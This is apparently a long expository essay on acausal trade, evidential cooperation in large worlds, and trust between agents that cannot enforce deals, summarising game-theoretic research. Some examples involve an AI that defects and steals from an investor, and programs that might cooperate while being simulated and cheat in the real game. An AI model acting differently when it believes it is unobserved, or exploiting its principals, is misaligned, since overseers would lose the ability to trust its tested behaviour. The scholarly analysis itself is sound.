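An equilibrium is useful only if agents can find it, so Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether pairs of small neural networks could learn to do so. They trained the networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, in which a network cooperates or defects by degrees, depending on how closely its output matches one of two target functions. Each network receives −1 under full mutual cooperation and −5 under full mutual defection. Each was given a noisy measure of how different the two networks were, and they took turns adjusting to each other.

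The networks started from random settings and learned to defect. In all 26 runs at least one network scored below −5, and the average was about −5.26. Cooperation is hard to start because defecting is the best reply to an opponent that doesn't use the signal, even though a policy of cooperating with similar policies is the best reply to itself.

The researchers then pretrained each network to do well against an exact copy of itself and against randomly generated opponents, which taught it to cooperate when the difference was low and defect when it was high. When these networks trained against each other, 26 of 28 runs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average score over all 28 runs was about −2.77, slightly nearer to full cooperation than to full defection, and the two networks in a pair usually scored almost the same.

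The result is encouraging but modest. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage, then quickly unlearned some of that cooperation. Like the simulated populations, they relied on many rounds of trial and error. A program outside both networks also measured the difference between them and gave each the result, whereas agents without contact would each have to estimate their similarity alone. If one agent changed its policy, the other would have a reason to respond only if the other's estimate also changed.

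## Agents that rely on similarity instead of inspection

The neural networks in that experiment received a measurement of each other, but some accounts of acausal trade don't require one. According to *Acausal Trade*, LessWrong's reference article, agents can trade without knowing what their partners are like or whether they exist. This seems to conflict with LessWrong's answer to Roko, which was that a threat needs a large amount of shared information.

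They are compatible because Roko's AI would have to deal with particular people, while the agent in the article deals with a population of possible agents. It estimates how likely various kinds of agent are to exist and what each kind would want, then puts effort into helping each kind according to that probability. It needs no facts about any individual, but it needs to know a good deal about the population, including how closely other agents' decisions correlate with its own. People already have a little of this knowledge, since anyone can be confident that there are strangers with similar goals, limits and minds.

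### Cooperation across a large universe

The most developed proposal of this kind is evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which Oesterheld introduced in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). It starts from the idea that the universe is probably large enough to contain many civilisations that can never affect one another. Some of their members would reason much as people on Earth do. Someone who follows EDT can treat their own decision to cooperate as evidence that these distant reasoners cooperate too, as they would when playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of themselves. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to ECL, presents it as a way to get more of what one values without physical interaction.

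Agents cooperate here by giving some weight to other agents' values when deciding what to do locally. This benefits only agents that care about what happens in places they will never see. A distant partner can help someone who wants less suffering anywhere, but not someone who only wants an ice cream. The gains come from differences in what each agent can do easily. For example, an agent that has already done most of what it can for its own goal gives up little by spending its remaining resources on someone else's.

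In the usual picture of acausal trade, each side predicts the other and makes its help depend on the prediction. In ECL, the parties don't respond to each other and are linked only because similar reasoning tends to reach similar conclusions. A reader of *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of answers to common objections, remarked that parties to ordinary acausal trade usually want to verify that the other is cooperating, whereas parties to ECL do not, and that learning a lot about one's partner might even be bad for ECL. That fits EDT. As the transparent version of Newcomb's problem showed, once an agent knows what its partner chose, its own choice is no longer evidence about the partner's choice.

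Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, sees no principled distinction between evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which relies on similarity between agents, and trade through mutual simulation. Unless its partner is an exact copy, an agent relying on similarity still has to work out what a somewhat different reasoner would conclude in a somewhat different situation, while that reasoner tries to work out the same thing about the agent. Treutlein thinks that people might be able to take part in ECL, but that trade through mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AIs.

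Someone with a tiny chance of influencing any given distant agent could still be confident of influencing many of them, if there are enough agents and the chances are at least partly independent. Similarly, if a box holds a million balls and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains about a thousand blue balls. But if the chances all depend on the same uncertainty, the person will probably influence no one, with a small chance of influencing everyone.

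### How strong the link must be

Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* works out when such a deal is worthwhile for both sides. The central quantity is correlational influence, which is how much an agent's own choice raises the probability it assigns to another agent making the matching choice.

When two agents face very different situations, it isn't obvious which of their choices match. Finnveden therefore compares how they decide instead of what they do. An agent could resolve to look for a joint plan that it expects to serve its own values better than pursuing them alone, that every other participant would also expect to gain from, and that is natural enough for all of them to find. This resolution doesn't depend on the agent's circumstances, so another agent makes the matching choice by adopting it too, even if the two end up with quite different jobs under the plan.

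Finnveden's agents are also called Alice and Bob, but here each has to act before seeing what the other does. Let *i*₁ be Alice's influence on Bob as she estimates it, *l*₁ what the plan costs her, and *g*₁ what she receives if Bob does his part. Let *i*₂, *l*₂ and *g*₂ be the same quantities for Bob. Then:

- Alice expects to gain if *i*₁ × *g*₁ exceeds *l*₁;
- Bob expects to gain if *i*₂ × *g*₂ exceeds *l*₂.

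If two agents can each pay $1 to give the other $3, and each has an influence of 0.5 on the other's choice, each expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by paying.

Now suppose that Bob can adjust how much he helps. Multiplying his help by some factor *k* multiplies both his cost and Alice's benefit by *k*. Alice gains only if *k* is greater than *l*₁/(*i*₁ × *g*₁), and Bob gains only if *k* is less than (*i*₂ × *g*₂)/*l*₂. A suitable *k* exists if the lower limit is below the upper one, which rearranges to:

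*i*₁ × *i*₂ × (*g*₂/*l*₁) × (*g*₁/*l*₂) > 1

The ratio *g*₂/*l*₁ is how much Bob gains for each unit Alice gives up. Finnveden calls it Alice's leverage at helping Bob, and *g*₁/*l*₂ is Bob's leverage at helping Alice. The condition is therefore that the product of the two influences and the two leverages exceeds 1.

In one of Finnveden's cases, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any sum to Alice. Their leverages are 5 and 1, so if each has an influence of 0.5, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25, which is above 1, and a deal is possible. Alice needs Bob to transfer more than $2, because she counts on only half of it, and Bob will pay no more than $2.50. A transfer of $2.33 gives each an expected gain of about 17 cents. If both were certain that the other would make the matching choice, any transfer between $1 and $5 would work. No deal would be possible if their influence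 fell below about 0.45 each.

In a second case, the agents have less influence and slightly more leverage. Alice wants as many paperclips as possible, and Bob wants as many staples as possible. Alice can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1, so each paperclip she gives up buys Bob six staples. Either item costs Bob $6 to make, so each staple he gives up buys Alice one paperclip. If each has an influence of 0.1, multiplying the influences by these exchange rates gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, which is far too low for a deal.

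### Many agents on each side

The paperclip case changes if the universe contains a huge number of agents like Alice and a huge number like Bob. Alice's decision to follow the plan is then evidence that other paperclip maximisers also follow it and give up paperclips. This increases the number of paperclips lost, but it makes a deal easier to reach.

With only two agents, Alice bore the whole cost of cooperating for certain, while her choice made Bob's help only 10 percentage points more likely. In a large population, her own sacrifice is negligible compared with the combined sacrifices of all the other paperclip maximisers, and her choice makes each of their sacrifices only somewhat more likely. Uncertainty therefore reduces the cost of cooperating as well as the benefit.

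Let *j*₁ be Alice's influence on others of her own kind and *j*₂ Bob's influence on others of his. If there are *n*₁ agents like Alice and *n*₂ like Bob, then:

- Alice's side gains if *n*₂ × *i*₁ × *g*₁ exceeds *n*₁ × *j*₁ × *l*₁;
- Bob's side gains if *n*₁ × *i*₂ × *g*₂ exceeds *n*₂ × *j*₂ × *l*₂.

If one side can adjust how much it helps, the population sizes cancel and the condition becomes:

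(*i*₁ × *i*₂)/(*j*₁ × *j*₂) × (*g*₂/*l*₁) × (*g*₁/*l*₂) > 1

Suppose each agent has an influence of 0.2 on its own kind and, as before, 0.1 on the other kind. The product is now (0.01/0.04) × 6 = 1.5, so a trade is possible. With these figures, a trade needs only 18 agents on each side, counting each agent's own sacrifice in full.

When there are enough agents, only relative influence matters, so influences of 0.001 and 0.002 give the same result as 0.1 and 0.2. Finnveden thinks agents will usually have more influence on their own kind than on the other. One side may be an exception, but Finnveden is fairly convinced that the product of the influences across kinds (*i*₁ × *i*₂) is smaller than the product of the influences within kinds (*j*₁ × *j*₂) in all reasonable situations. The two leverages must be large enough to compensate. If each side has half as much influence on the other kind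 as on its own, the leverages must multiply to more than 4.

Influence may also run in only one direction. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* considers a ring in which Alice influences Bob, Bob influences Charlie and Charlie influences Alice. It suggests that Alice should help Charlie, even though she has no influence over him. Charlie then has a reason to help Bob, and Bob has a reason to help Alice.

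These calculations assume much knowledge. In the many-agent version, every paperclip maximiser must be in the same situation as Alice, every staple maximiser must be in the same situation as Bob, and all of this must be common knowledge. The agents must also agree on how many of each kind there are, but they might rationally disagree because each could treat its own existence as evidence that its kind is common. Finnveden is optimistic that some variation and uncertainty would not ruin cooperation, but admits that it would make fair deals harder to find.

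A three-player game shows that the search for a plan that suits everyone can also fail:

- Player 1 can press a button that costs players 1 and 3 $1 each and gives player 2 $3.
- Player 2 can press one that costs players 2 and 3 $1 each and gives player 1 $3.
- Player 3 can press one that costs player 3 $1 and gives players 1 and 2 $1 each.

If players 1 and 2 cooperate and ignore player 3, they get $2 each and player 3 loses $2. If all three press their buttons, the total is only $3, so giving players 1 and 2 at least $2 each would leave player 3 worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Players 1 and 2 therefore have good reason to leave player 3 out. Player 3 would prefer that nobody cooperated, so "cooperate, and others will too" gives player 3 no reason to cooperate.

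### What the agents must believe about one another

Treutlein's model is more general. It has many players in separate universes, and each player has a type, which consists of its values and its options. All the players start from the same prior, which assigns a probability to every possible combination of types. Each player then learns its own type and updates its beliefs about the others. The players choose a compromise as if they were bargaining, although they never negotiate.

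If there are very many players, a player can ignore what it produces for itself in its own universe. Whether a compromise benefits its type then depends on two sums:

- what it gains from each other type's cooperation, multiplied by the probability it assigns to meeting that type;
- what it loses through its own type's concessions, multiplied by the probability it assigns to meeting its own type.

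The compromise is worthwhile if the gains are larger than the losses. An agent that is certain everyone shares its type has nobody to trade with. Doubting that another type reasons in the right way has the same effect as thinking that type is rarer. If Alice is unsure whether anyone reasons like her, her doubt need not affect the decision, because it scales down both the gains and the losses. But it does matter if she thinks agents with her own values are more likely to reason like her than agents with other values.

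The shared prior is a strong assumption. Treutlein warns that relaxing it could further reduce the gains or "completely break the analysis". In practice, different types are likely to know different amounts. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR is an older name for ECL) points out that value systems may differ in how much they know about others and how much others know about them. For instance, if all the intelligent beings on a planet had evolved the same values, they would find it hard to guess what anyone else might want.

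The agents also have to settle on the same compromise. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, in which a player's beliefs about what others do can vary with its own action. Every action the player might actually take must have the best expected result, given what taking it would indicate about the others. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, and so does any outcome that is at least as good for every type as when each agent pursues only its own values. This leaves a vast number of possible bargains, as is also the case for programs that can read each other.

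Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution as a natural point for separate reasoners to settle on. Putting everyone's values on a common scale and maximising the total seems simpler, but some ways of doing this would leave certain agents worse off than with no deal. The Nash solution also needs a baseline for measuring each party's gains. Its result can be unstable, because a subgroup may do better with its own arrangement, as players 1 and 2 do in Finnveden's game.

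The model also excludes agents who care about average happiness across all universes, because it assumes that a player's total value comes from adding up the value it gets from each universe. It assumes, too, that players can commit to a compromise. If there are nearly as many types as players, a player can no longer ignore what it produces for itself, which brings back the difficulties of the two-agent case.

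### Doubt reduces the gains twice

Treutlein's treatment of uncertainty builds on a simpler model that Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, published in 2017. Armstrong imagined separate rooms, each of which may contain an agent. An agent can act only in its own room and can sacrifice some of its own goal to advance the goals of others. The agents never meet, and they aren't sure which rooms are occupied, how many rooms there are or what the others want.

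In the two-room case, each agent finds it harder to help the other the more it has already given. After giving *x* units of benefit, it loses *x* for each further unit, so its total loss from giving *x* units is *x*²/2. If both agents certainly exist and reason alike, each gives 1 unit, loses 0.5 and receives 1 in return, for a net gain of 0.5.

Now suppose each thinks the other exists with probability *q*. Each should give only until the loss from giving one more unit reaches *q*. It therefore gives *q* units at a total loss of *q*²/2, and has probability *q* of receiving *q* units, an expected gain of *q*². The expected net gain is *q*²/2. If *q* falls from 1 to 0.5, the expected net gain falls to a quarter, and if *q* falls to 0.1, it falls to a hundredth. Armstrong called this the "double decrease". Each agent expects help from fewer partners, and each remaining partner also gives less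 because it expects less in return.

The second reduction appears when agents doubt that their partners exist, or when a single favour can benefit several partners at once. Having fewer partners does not cause it by itself. If three agents certainly exist and each has to help the others separately, each gives up 1 in total and receives 2, for a net gain of 1. This is twice the gain with one partner, so losing a known partner reduces the gain only in proportion.

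How severe the double decrease is depends on how quickly returns diminish. Treutlein works through two examples in which two types divide their resources using the Nash solution. In one, value rises with the square root of the resources spent. In the other it rises with their logarithm, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value. These are the gains from trade, relative to what each type could achieve alone, when the logarithmic types have a billion units of resources:

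| Probability that another player is of the other type | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 41% | 93% |
| **25%** | 5% | 30% |
| **10%** | 0.6% | 9% |

With logarithmic returns, a deal remains valuable even when each type thinks the other is fairly rare, because a small share of the other's resources is still worth a lot. The gains from such a deal nearly vanish if returns follow a square root instead.

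Armstrong concluded that the main obstacles to acausal trade are practical. Agents may be so unusual that no one would guess they exist, and they can't tell distant partners that they do. They may have incompatible goals or ideas of fairness, or their designers may have built them not to trade. He thought a lot of trade might happen anyway if there were absurdly many potential agents, but warned that these partners exist only in the imagination of the agent making the trade.

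### Norms instead of separate deals

Critch, who proved the version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, argued in 2023 that the usual focus on pairs of civilisations reaching a deal by simulating each other is a mistake. Critch thinks that reasoned arguments would take much less computation than simulations, as proofs can for programs, and that looking for one partner at a time would be inefficient. A civilisation would do better to work out what a great many others would value or tolerate and act on that, since all of them might then respond to the same behaviour.

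The result would be a set of widely shared norms, which Critch calls "acausal normalcy" because he expects many of them to resemble ordinary human ones. His main candidates concern respect for boundaries, such as getting people's consent before entering their home or, for an alien civilisation, getting humanity's consent before visiting Earth. He regards moral philosophy as a rough attempt to work out these norms, since moral philosophers consider what reflective beings would agree on if they knew that others were considering the same question.

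Critch points to Payor's lemma, a simpler relative of Löb's theorem, to show that this needn't be circular. Suppose a community will uphold a norm if it can prove the statement "if it is provable that we uphold the norm, then we uphold it." It follows in a few lines of logic that the community upholds the norm.

Broad norms greatly reduce what each agent has to know. A civilisation that respects boundaries only has to guess that most agents would rather not be invaded, whereas making paperclips for a distant partner requires guessing that someone wants them. Such norms may also have high leverage, in Finnveden's terms, because leaving others alone often takes little sacrifice and spares them a lot of harm. They therefore seem more plausible than elaborate trades when agents know little about each other.

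The argument is much weaker on which norms civilisations would adopt. Critch gives intuitive reasons for favouring boundaries but doesn't try to prove that most civilisations would agree. Wei Dai asked why civilisations wouldn't merge their goals into a single one instead, and noted that much of this imagined society might be AIs that other civilisations had created by accident. Critch replied that merging is risky when a partner may have exaggerated its preferences to get a larger share, so the parties would first need norms about when and how to merge. He does not expect AIs to discover and obey such norms automatically.

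### Do similar reasoners want different things?

All of these proposals need agents that reason alike but want different things. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that this combination is common enough to guide what humans and early AIs do, and thinks the same is probably true for advanced superintelligences. On DiGiovanni's model of decision-making, agents' choices plausibly correlate much more with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't.

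Jim Buhler makes a similar argument in detail in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2025). Buhler accepts that ECL is right in theory but argues that it shouldn't change what anyone does. Buhler wrote the piece in 2023, no longer stands by all of it, and says that DiGiovanni makes the same case better.

Buhler argues that two agents need compatible decision theories, similar ways of processing information and compatible evidence to make matching decisions. Buhler thinks this match is much more fragile than supporters of ECL assume, since even the same person might reach a different conclusion depending on their mood or on who presented the argument. When two agents do match, the most likely explanation is a shared origin, such as similar genes, experiences or design. These also shape what agents value, so a person's closest matches probably share the person's values.

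Buhler illustrates this with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which Alice, just after lunch, plays against either her pre-lunch self or a random superrational alien. She should be far more confident that her pre-lunch self will choose as she does. But the two Alices want nearly the same things, so they have little to trade.

Finnveden's inequality implies that a deal in the paperclip case, where the two sides have equal influence on each other, requires that influence to be at least 41% of each side's influence on its own kind. If it were only 1%, the two leverages would have to multiply to more than 10,000. A larger universe would increase the total gains if a deal were possible, but it wouldn't make one possible, because the population sizes cancel.

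Supporters can reply that the relevant choice is more abstract than Buhler allows. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests that many different agents would find it natural to commit to benefiting the combined values of everyone who cooperates in this way. If such a commitment is possible and agents are in similar positions when they consider it, their choices could match even though their later actions have nothing in common. Finnveden's abstract way of deciding relies on the same idea.

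This is the best reply, but it depends on the commitment being real. Sincerely intending to help others doesn't force a person's future self to do it. When helping would require a large sacrifice, the future self makes a new decision in a very specific situation, and its matches are whoever decides similarly in that situation. People could try to change their values so that they would follow through, but that would be a drastic step to base on such an uncertain argument. Agents that can bind themselves reliably have a stronger case for relying on abstract similarity.

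Agents that rely on similarity must also guess what the matching agents want. Supporters hope that even a narrow group of matching agents would have values roughly representative of some larger and more predictable class, such as civilisations that arose by evolution. Buhler replies that there is no reason to expect this, and that someone who guesses wrong gives up resources for nothing. Estimates of the benefit differ accordingly. According to *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Oesterheld thinks that acting on ECL does about as much for his values as multiplying his resources by 1.5 to 5, while Buhler would act as though ECL did not exist.

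The objection puts the burden of proof on anyone who recommends a specific trade that requires a large sacrifice, though it does not show that cooperation through similarity is impossible. It applies less strongly to widely valued forms of cooperation that require little sacrifice, because they need less correlation and less knowledge of what others want.

### Threats against a particular person

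Similarity supports cooperation much better than it supports a threat against one person. A threat gives someone a reason to comply only if punishment is more likely after refusal than after compliance. An agent that knows only how common various kinds of reasoner are cannot tell whether a particular person refused. It could punish everyone of that kind or no one, but neither policy gives that person a reason to comply. A distant agent can, however, promote the values of a whole population without finding out who cooperated, because in ECL each member's reason to cooperate comes from the correlation between its choice and the choices of similar agents, rather than from a reward for its own behaviour.

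The agent could instead threaten to punish the whole population if it estimates that most members have refused. A member who follows EDT might then treat their own refusal as a sign that others were refusing and that punishment was more likely. But the threatener must still be willing to punish at a loss, and similarity may give it a reason not to. Two similar agents in the prisoner's dilemma can match each other's choices by both cooperating, but punishing someone doesn't correspond to giving in to a threat. If anything, a threatener resolute enough to punish at a loss should expect similar reasoners to be resolute enough to refuse at a loss. In the earlier notation for threats, *p*₁ could then be lower than *p*₀, in which case following through would never benefit the threatener.

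An agent that threatens others would also get evidence that similar agents elsewhere are making threats, possibly against things it values. Treutlein describes a milder version of this effect, which Oesterheld pointed out. Someone who campaigns for their own values gets evidence that agents with other values are campaigning for theirs, and the campaigns may cancel out.

Coercion could still affect a general compromise through the baseline from which players measure their gains. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players would get 3 each by pursuing their own interests, but one of them can reduce the other's payoff to −3 while keeping 2. If that outcome is the baseline, the Nash solution gives the threatened player 2.5 and the other 4.75. The threatened player does worse than with no deal, yet Treutlein proves that this is also a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein thinks coercion should not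 matter in ECL, since nobody makes an explicit threat, but does not rule it out. The threatened side would have to expect everyone to adopt the hostile baseline, even though a baseline in which each side pursues its own interests is at least as natural and better for the threatened side.

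## What trust has to cover when nobody can enforce a deal

An agent can know a lot about how its partner decides and still have no assurance that the partner will do its part. People who make ordinary bargains have the same worry, but they have institutions to address it.

### What courts, reputation and repeated dealing supply

*Governance Institutions and Economic Activity* (Dixit, 2009) quotes Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that whoever performs first under a contract has no assurance that the other party will perform afterwards. Fear that the other will not perform can prevent a deal that would benefit both. A court removes this fear by penalising a breach, so the first party can deal with a stranger by relying on the court rather than on the stranger's character.

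Trade associations do similar work through private arbitration. Their arbitrators often understand a dispute better than a judge would, and they can drive an offender out of business by having other members shun it. But each member is tempted to make a quiet deal with the offender. Dixit describes boycotts that guard against this by extending to anyone who trades with the offender, then to anyone who trades with that person, and so on. Reputation therefore provides both a record of what a party has done before and a reason for that party to behave well now.

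Two parties who deal repeatedly can build up a track record with each other. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as reduced monitoring. In its model, each check on a partner's move slightly reduces the agent's payoff. One strategy checks every round until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a set margin, then checks only occasionally. If it catches a defection, it goes back to playing tit for tat. Checking less saves effort and lets the agent overlook a stray mistake that would end cooperation between two players who watch each other constantly. This kind of trust increased cooperation most where the temptation to defect was strong.

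The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust adds that anyone who trusts accepts some risk of being let down. The model represents that risk with a second strategy, which cooperates until it has earned the partner's trust and then defects. A partner that has always cooperated so far might be following either strategy.

Agents without contact make a single deal, so neither can observe the other for a while before becoming less cautious. Each has only the estimate of the other that it formed before it acted.

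### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives the standard example of a promise that nobody can enforce. His car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and the only other driver is a stranger. He offers her a large reward to take him home, but he can't pay until he gets there. He is transparent, meaning that a blush or his tone of voice gives away every lie, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. He knows that paying would be worse for him once he is home, so the stranger can see it too, and she leaves him in the desert.

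According to Parfit, the stranded man cannot simply decide to keep his promise, even though that decision would get him home. His reason is that nobody can decide to do something they know they will not do. As long as the man knows that he never acts against his own interests, he knows that he won't pay. He would be better off if he were trustworthy and kept his promises even at a loss.

*Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an online article about a later version of the case, points out that honesty could be worthwhile even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces. Suppose the hitchhiker values his life at $1,000,000 and the reward is $1,000. If the driver picks up 60% of the people who would pay and 40% of those who would not, being a payer is worth $599,400 on average and being a non-payer $400,000. This is the earlier inequality for promises, with the driver as the responsive party. A CDT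 agent still dies in the desert if the driver reads him correctly, because the agent knows he will see no reason to pay once he reaches the city.

An honest hitchhiker gains nothing from his honesty if the driver can't detect it. She needs some reason to believe him, and how strong it must be depends on the stakes. A trip that costs her $100 in time and fuel is worth making if she thinks he is more than 10% likely to pay.

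### Four ways the driver could be wrong

The driver sees a face, hears an offer and expects to be paid $1,000 in the city. Her expectation could be wrong in four ways, each of which could also undermine a bargain between agents who have no contact with each other.

A person's face might not show what he will do. Similarly, the source code a party shares might not be the code it runs. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) warn of such fake code in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. If both parties can freely supply it, the theorem by Duclaux and colleagues on undetectable deviations applies. More information could replace trust here, because which program runs is a matter of fact that someone with access to the machine might be able to check. But a check that relies on the other side's equipment also requires trust in that equipment, and nobody can inspect a machine that won't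 exist until after their death.

The hitchhiker could also mean what he says in the desert and change his mind in the city. A program's owner could change its code after sharing it. The driver in *Parfit's Hitchhiker* tries to guard against this by asking whether the hitchhiker is trying to think one thing now while knowing that he will probably think another later. Information about what would make the other party change can replace some of the trust needed. It would have to cover everything that might happen to that party in the meantime, including what other people might do to it, so a longer delay leaves more to trust. Cryptographic systems that no single party controls can hold someone to a commitment, but both parties would need access to the same system, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* notes that such systems introduce security risks of their own.

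A third danger is that a party misrepresents facts that only it knows, such as what it owns or how well it would do without a deal. A weak country, for example, has a reason to look strong before it bargains over territory. Agents without contact don't send each other reports, but an agent that expects others to model it might leave something misleading for them to find. Inspection could replace trust here, but it may expose more than a party can safely reveal.

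Both parties might be honest but have different deals in mind. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game with two ways of cooperating, in which each player gains 25 if they choose the same way and loses 999 if they choose different ones. The first player can also decline to take part and gain nothing. Even if the first player is sure that the other will cooperate, taking part is worthwhile only if they are more than 97.6% likely to choose the same way. The problem is solved if one player can see the other's choice before making their own, but not if each is waiting to follow the other.

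### Paying to check

Kovařík and colleagues also studied what happens when one side can check the other at a price. In their main example, an investor with $100,000 considers letting a company's AI manage it. These are the gains and losses, in thousands of dollars:

| | The AI cooperates | The AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The investor trusts it** | Investor 25, company 25 | Investor −100, company 150 |
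| **The investor walks out** | 0 each | 0 each |

If the investor trusted the AI, the company would do best to have it steal everything. She expects this, so she refuses the deal. Now suppose the company shares some of the AI's code, and she can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it in a sandbox and learn exactly what the AI will do. The AI can't tell whether it is in the sandbox, or at least can't change its behavior in response.

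If the investor always checked, the company would always make the AI cooperate. But she would then waste $7,000 each time, and if she stopped checking, the company would be tempted to steal. In equilibrium, both sides therefore randomise. The company makes the AI defect 7% of the time, and the investor checks five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly.

Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. If the investor trusts blindly, she averages 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250. Checking earns her the same, because it avoids the theft but costs $7,000. The company gets $25,000 by cooperating and averages the same by defecting, which gives it a one-in-six chance of $150,000. Both do much better than if she had walked out, although the AI robs her about once in 86 deals.

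If a check cost only $1,000, she would still check five times in six, because that rate leaves the company with nothing to gain by defecting more, and the price of a check doesn't affect the company. The cheaper check would instead lower the company's defection rate to 1%. If a check cost more than $20,000, the arrangement would no longer be worthwhile for her.

The main theorem generalises this example to games in which lack of trust is the only obstacle. These are games in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the second player could visibly commit to a move before the first player chose. Kovařík and colleagues proved that, apart from some games with tied payoffs, the option to check creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any they had before, provided that checking reduces the checker's payoff by a small enough amount. The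 players may not reach that equilibrium, because an investor who expects the company to defect most of the time will still walk out without checking.

In other games, the ability to check harms both sides. Suppose two people could start a profitable business together, but the first will keep their share in an account protected by a four-letter password. The second would never risk guessing it, since a wrong guess leads to jail. But if the second could easily simulate the first person's choice of password, they would steal the money, so the first refuses to go into business.

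The theorem also assumes that a check reveals the exact move. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In the paper's version, a borrower sends a robot to ask an investor for $100,000. The robot will either split a $40,000 profit with her or steal the loan. For $2,000, she can learn how likely the robot is to cooperate, but not whether it actually will.

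The borrower has no reason to send a robot that always cooperates, because an investor who has paid for a check will still lend to one that cooperates 99% of the time. By the same reasoning, he can lower the cooperation rate to just above 83.3%, where lending is only slightly better for her than walking out. But then the check would gain her less than the $2,000 it costs, so she won't buy it. Without it she can't safely lend, so the only equilibrium is for her to walk out.

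Checking becomes useful again if she can trust the robot partially. Suppose she can secretly choose an arrangement that halves the profit but caps her loss at $25,000. If the robot's rate of cooperation fell below about 88%, she would switch to it and the borrower would earn less, so he has a reason to keep the rate higher. Both sides can then profit if the check is cheap enough.

This works only because the robot can't tell how much she has trusted it. Kovařík and colleagues proved that this kind of check never helps when the robot sees the investor's move before acting. The Bob who runs after Alice's time is in the same position, since he will know exactly what she left him. If he can randomise in a way she can't foresee, paying to study his program would not make a deal possible in this model.

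### Revealing a secret on conditions

Checking a partner's private facts raises a different problem, because the partner may have good reason to hide them. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war over some territory. The first country offers a split, and they fight if the second refuses. The first doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes an offer that a strong country will refuse. If the second country is in fact strong, they fight a war that harms both sides.

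A strong country could avoid the war by letting inspectors verify its strength. Economists have shown that facts often come out this way when parties can prove them, because those with good news reveal it and others infer that anyone who stays silent has bad news. But here the strong country also has a weak point in one of two places, and the inspectors would discover which. Its opponent would lose more from a sneak attack on the wrong place than it would gain from one on the right place, so it won't attack on a guess, but it would attack if an inspection revealed the location. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war goes ahead.

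DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with devices that reveal a secret only to a party that has committed to using it properly. Each player's device checks the others' devices. If they are all the agreed devices, it reveals its owner's private information and carries out the deal. If one player has submitted a different device, the remaining devices punish that player and reveal nothing to it. In the example, the second country would reveal its strength and its weak point only to a country already bound to offer an acceptable split and not to attack.

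They proved that such devices can support any achievable outcome that gives each player, whatever its private facts, at least as much as it could expect while the others punished it and kept their secrets. The theorem needs several conditions:

- The players can prove their private facts but can't fake them.
- They start with the same probabilities for what those facts might be.
- They have a shared source of random numbers.
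- Each device can reliably identify the others.

To avoid requiring an exact match between devices, DiGiovanni and Clifton also designed a program that extends GroundedFairBot's method of simulating its opponent. It usually reveals its private information and cooperates only if the other programs do the same, but with a small probability, ε, it does both unconditionally, so a cheat can gain a little. If ε is 1%, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game, and if ε is 5%, at most about 11%. The programs must not be able to detect how deep they are in the chain of simulations, because one that could might cooperate while others were simulating it and then cheat in the real game.

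Sharing the code may itself give the secret away. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AIs could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read one another's code and report only what the devices allowed. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their framework as an ideal that neither human institutions nor AI systems could meet at the time of writing.

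Agents without contact can't set up such a box. They also can't control what others learn about them, since a model detailed enough to predict an agent's decision may also contain that agent's secrets. Without contact, the second country could not turn the inspectors away. It would have to hope that a rival able to work out its strength either could not find its weak point or would not exploit it.

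### Whether a good predictor still needs trust

If the driver can predict accurately enough whether the hitchhiker will pay, she doesn't need to worry separately about feigned sincerity, a change of heart, a hidden fact or a misunderstanding, because her forecast already accounts for them. Accurate prediction may therefore make trust unnecessary for her, but the hitchhiker also needs to know that she can predict him.

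Suppose a driver can perfectly predict whether a hitchhiker will pay her after the ride, but he is sure that she can't. If he keeps promises only when it benefits him, he sees no reason to become someone who would pay. She foresees this and drives on, so they lose a deal that would have helped both. A hitchhiker who keeps promises as a matter of character would get the ride without knowing anything about her abilities.

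Sometimes the hitchhiker does better as someone who pays even if he only suspects that the driver can read faces. Suppose he thinks that she either reads faces perfectly or gives everyone a ride. If his life is worth $1,000,000 to him and the reward is $1,000, he does better as a payer if he thinks the chance that she reads faces is above 0.1%. If he is in no danger and the ride is worth only $1,500 to him, that chance has to be above two-thirds.

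The predicted party also has to know whether anyone is checking. Kovařík and colleagues point out that their simulating player can choose whether to check, whereas philosophers usually assume that the predictor in Newcomb's problem always makes a prediction and acts on it. The company in their example has a reason to make its AI cooperate only if it expects the investor to check at least five times in six. Even if the investor's checks were flawless, the company could still prefer to steal if it thought she rarely made them.

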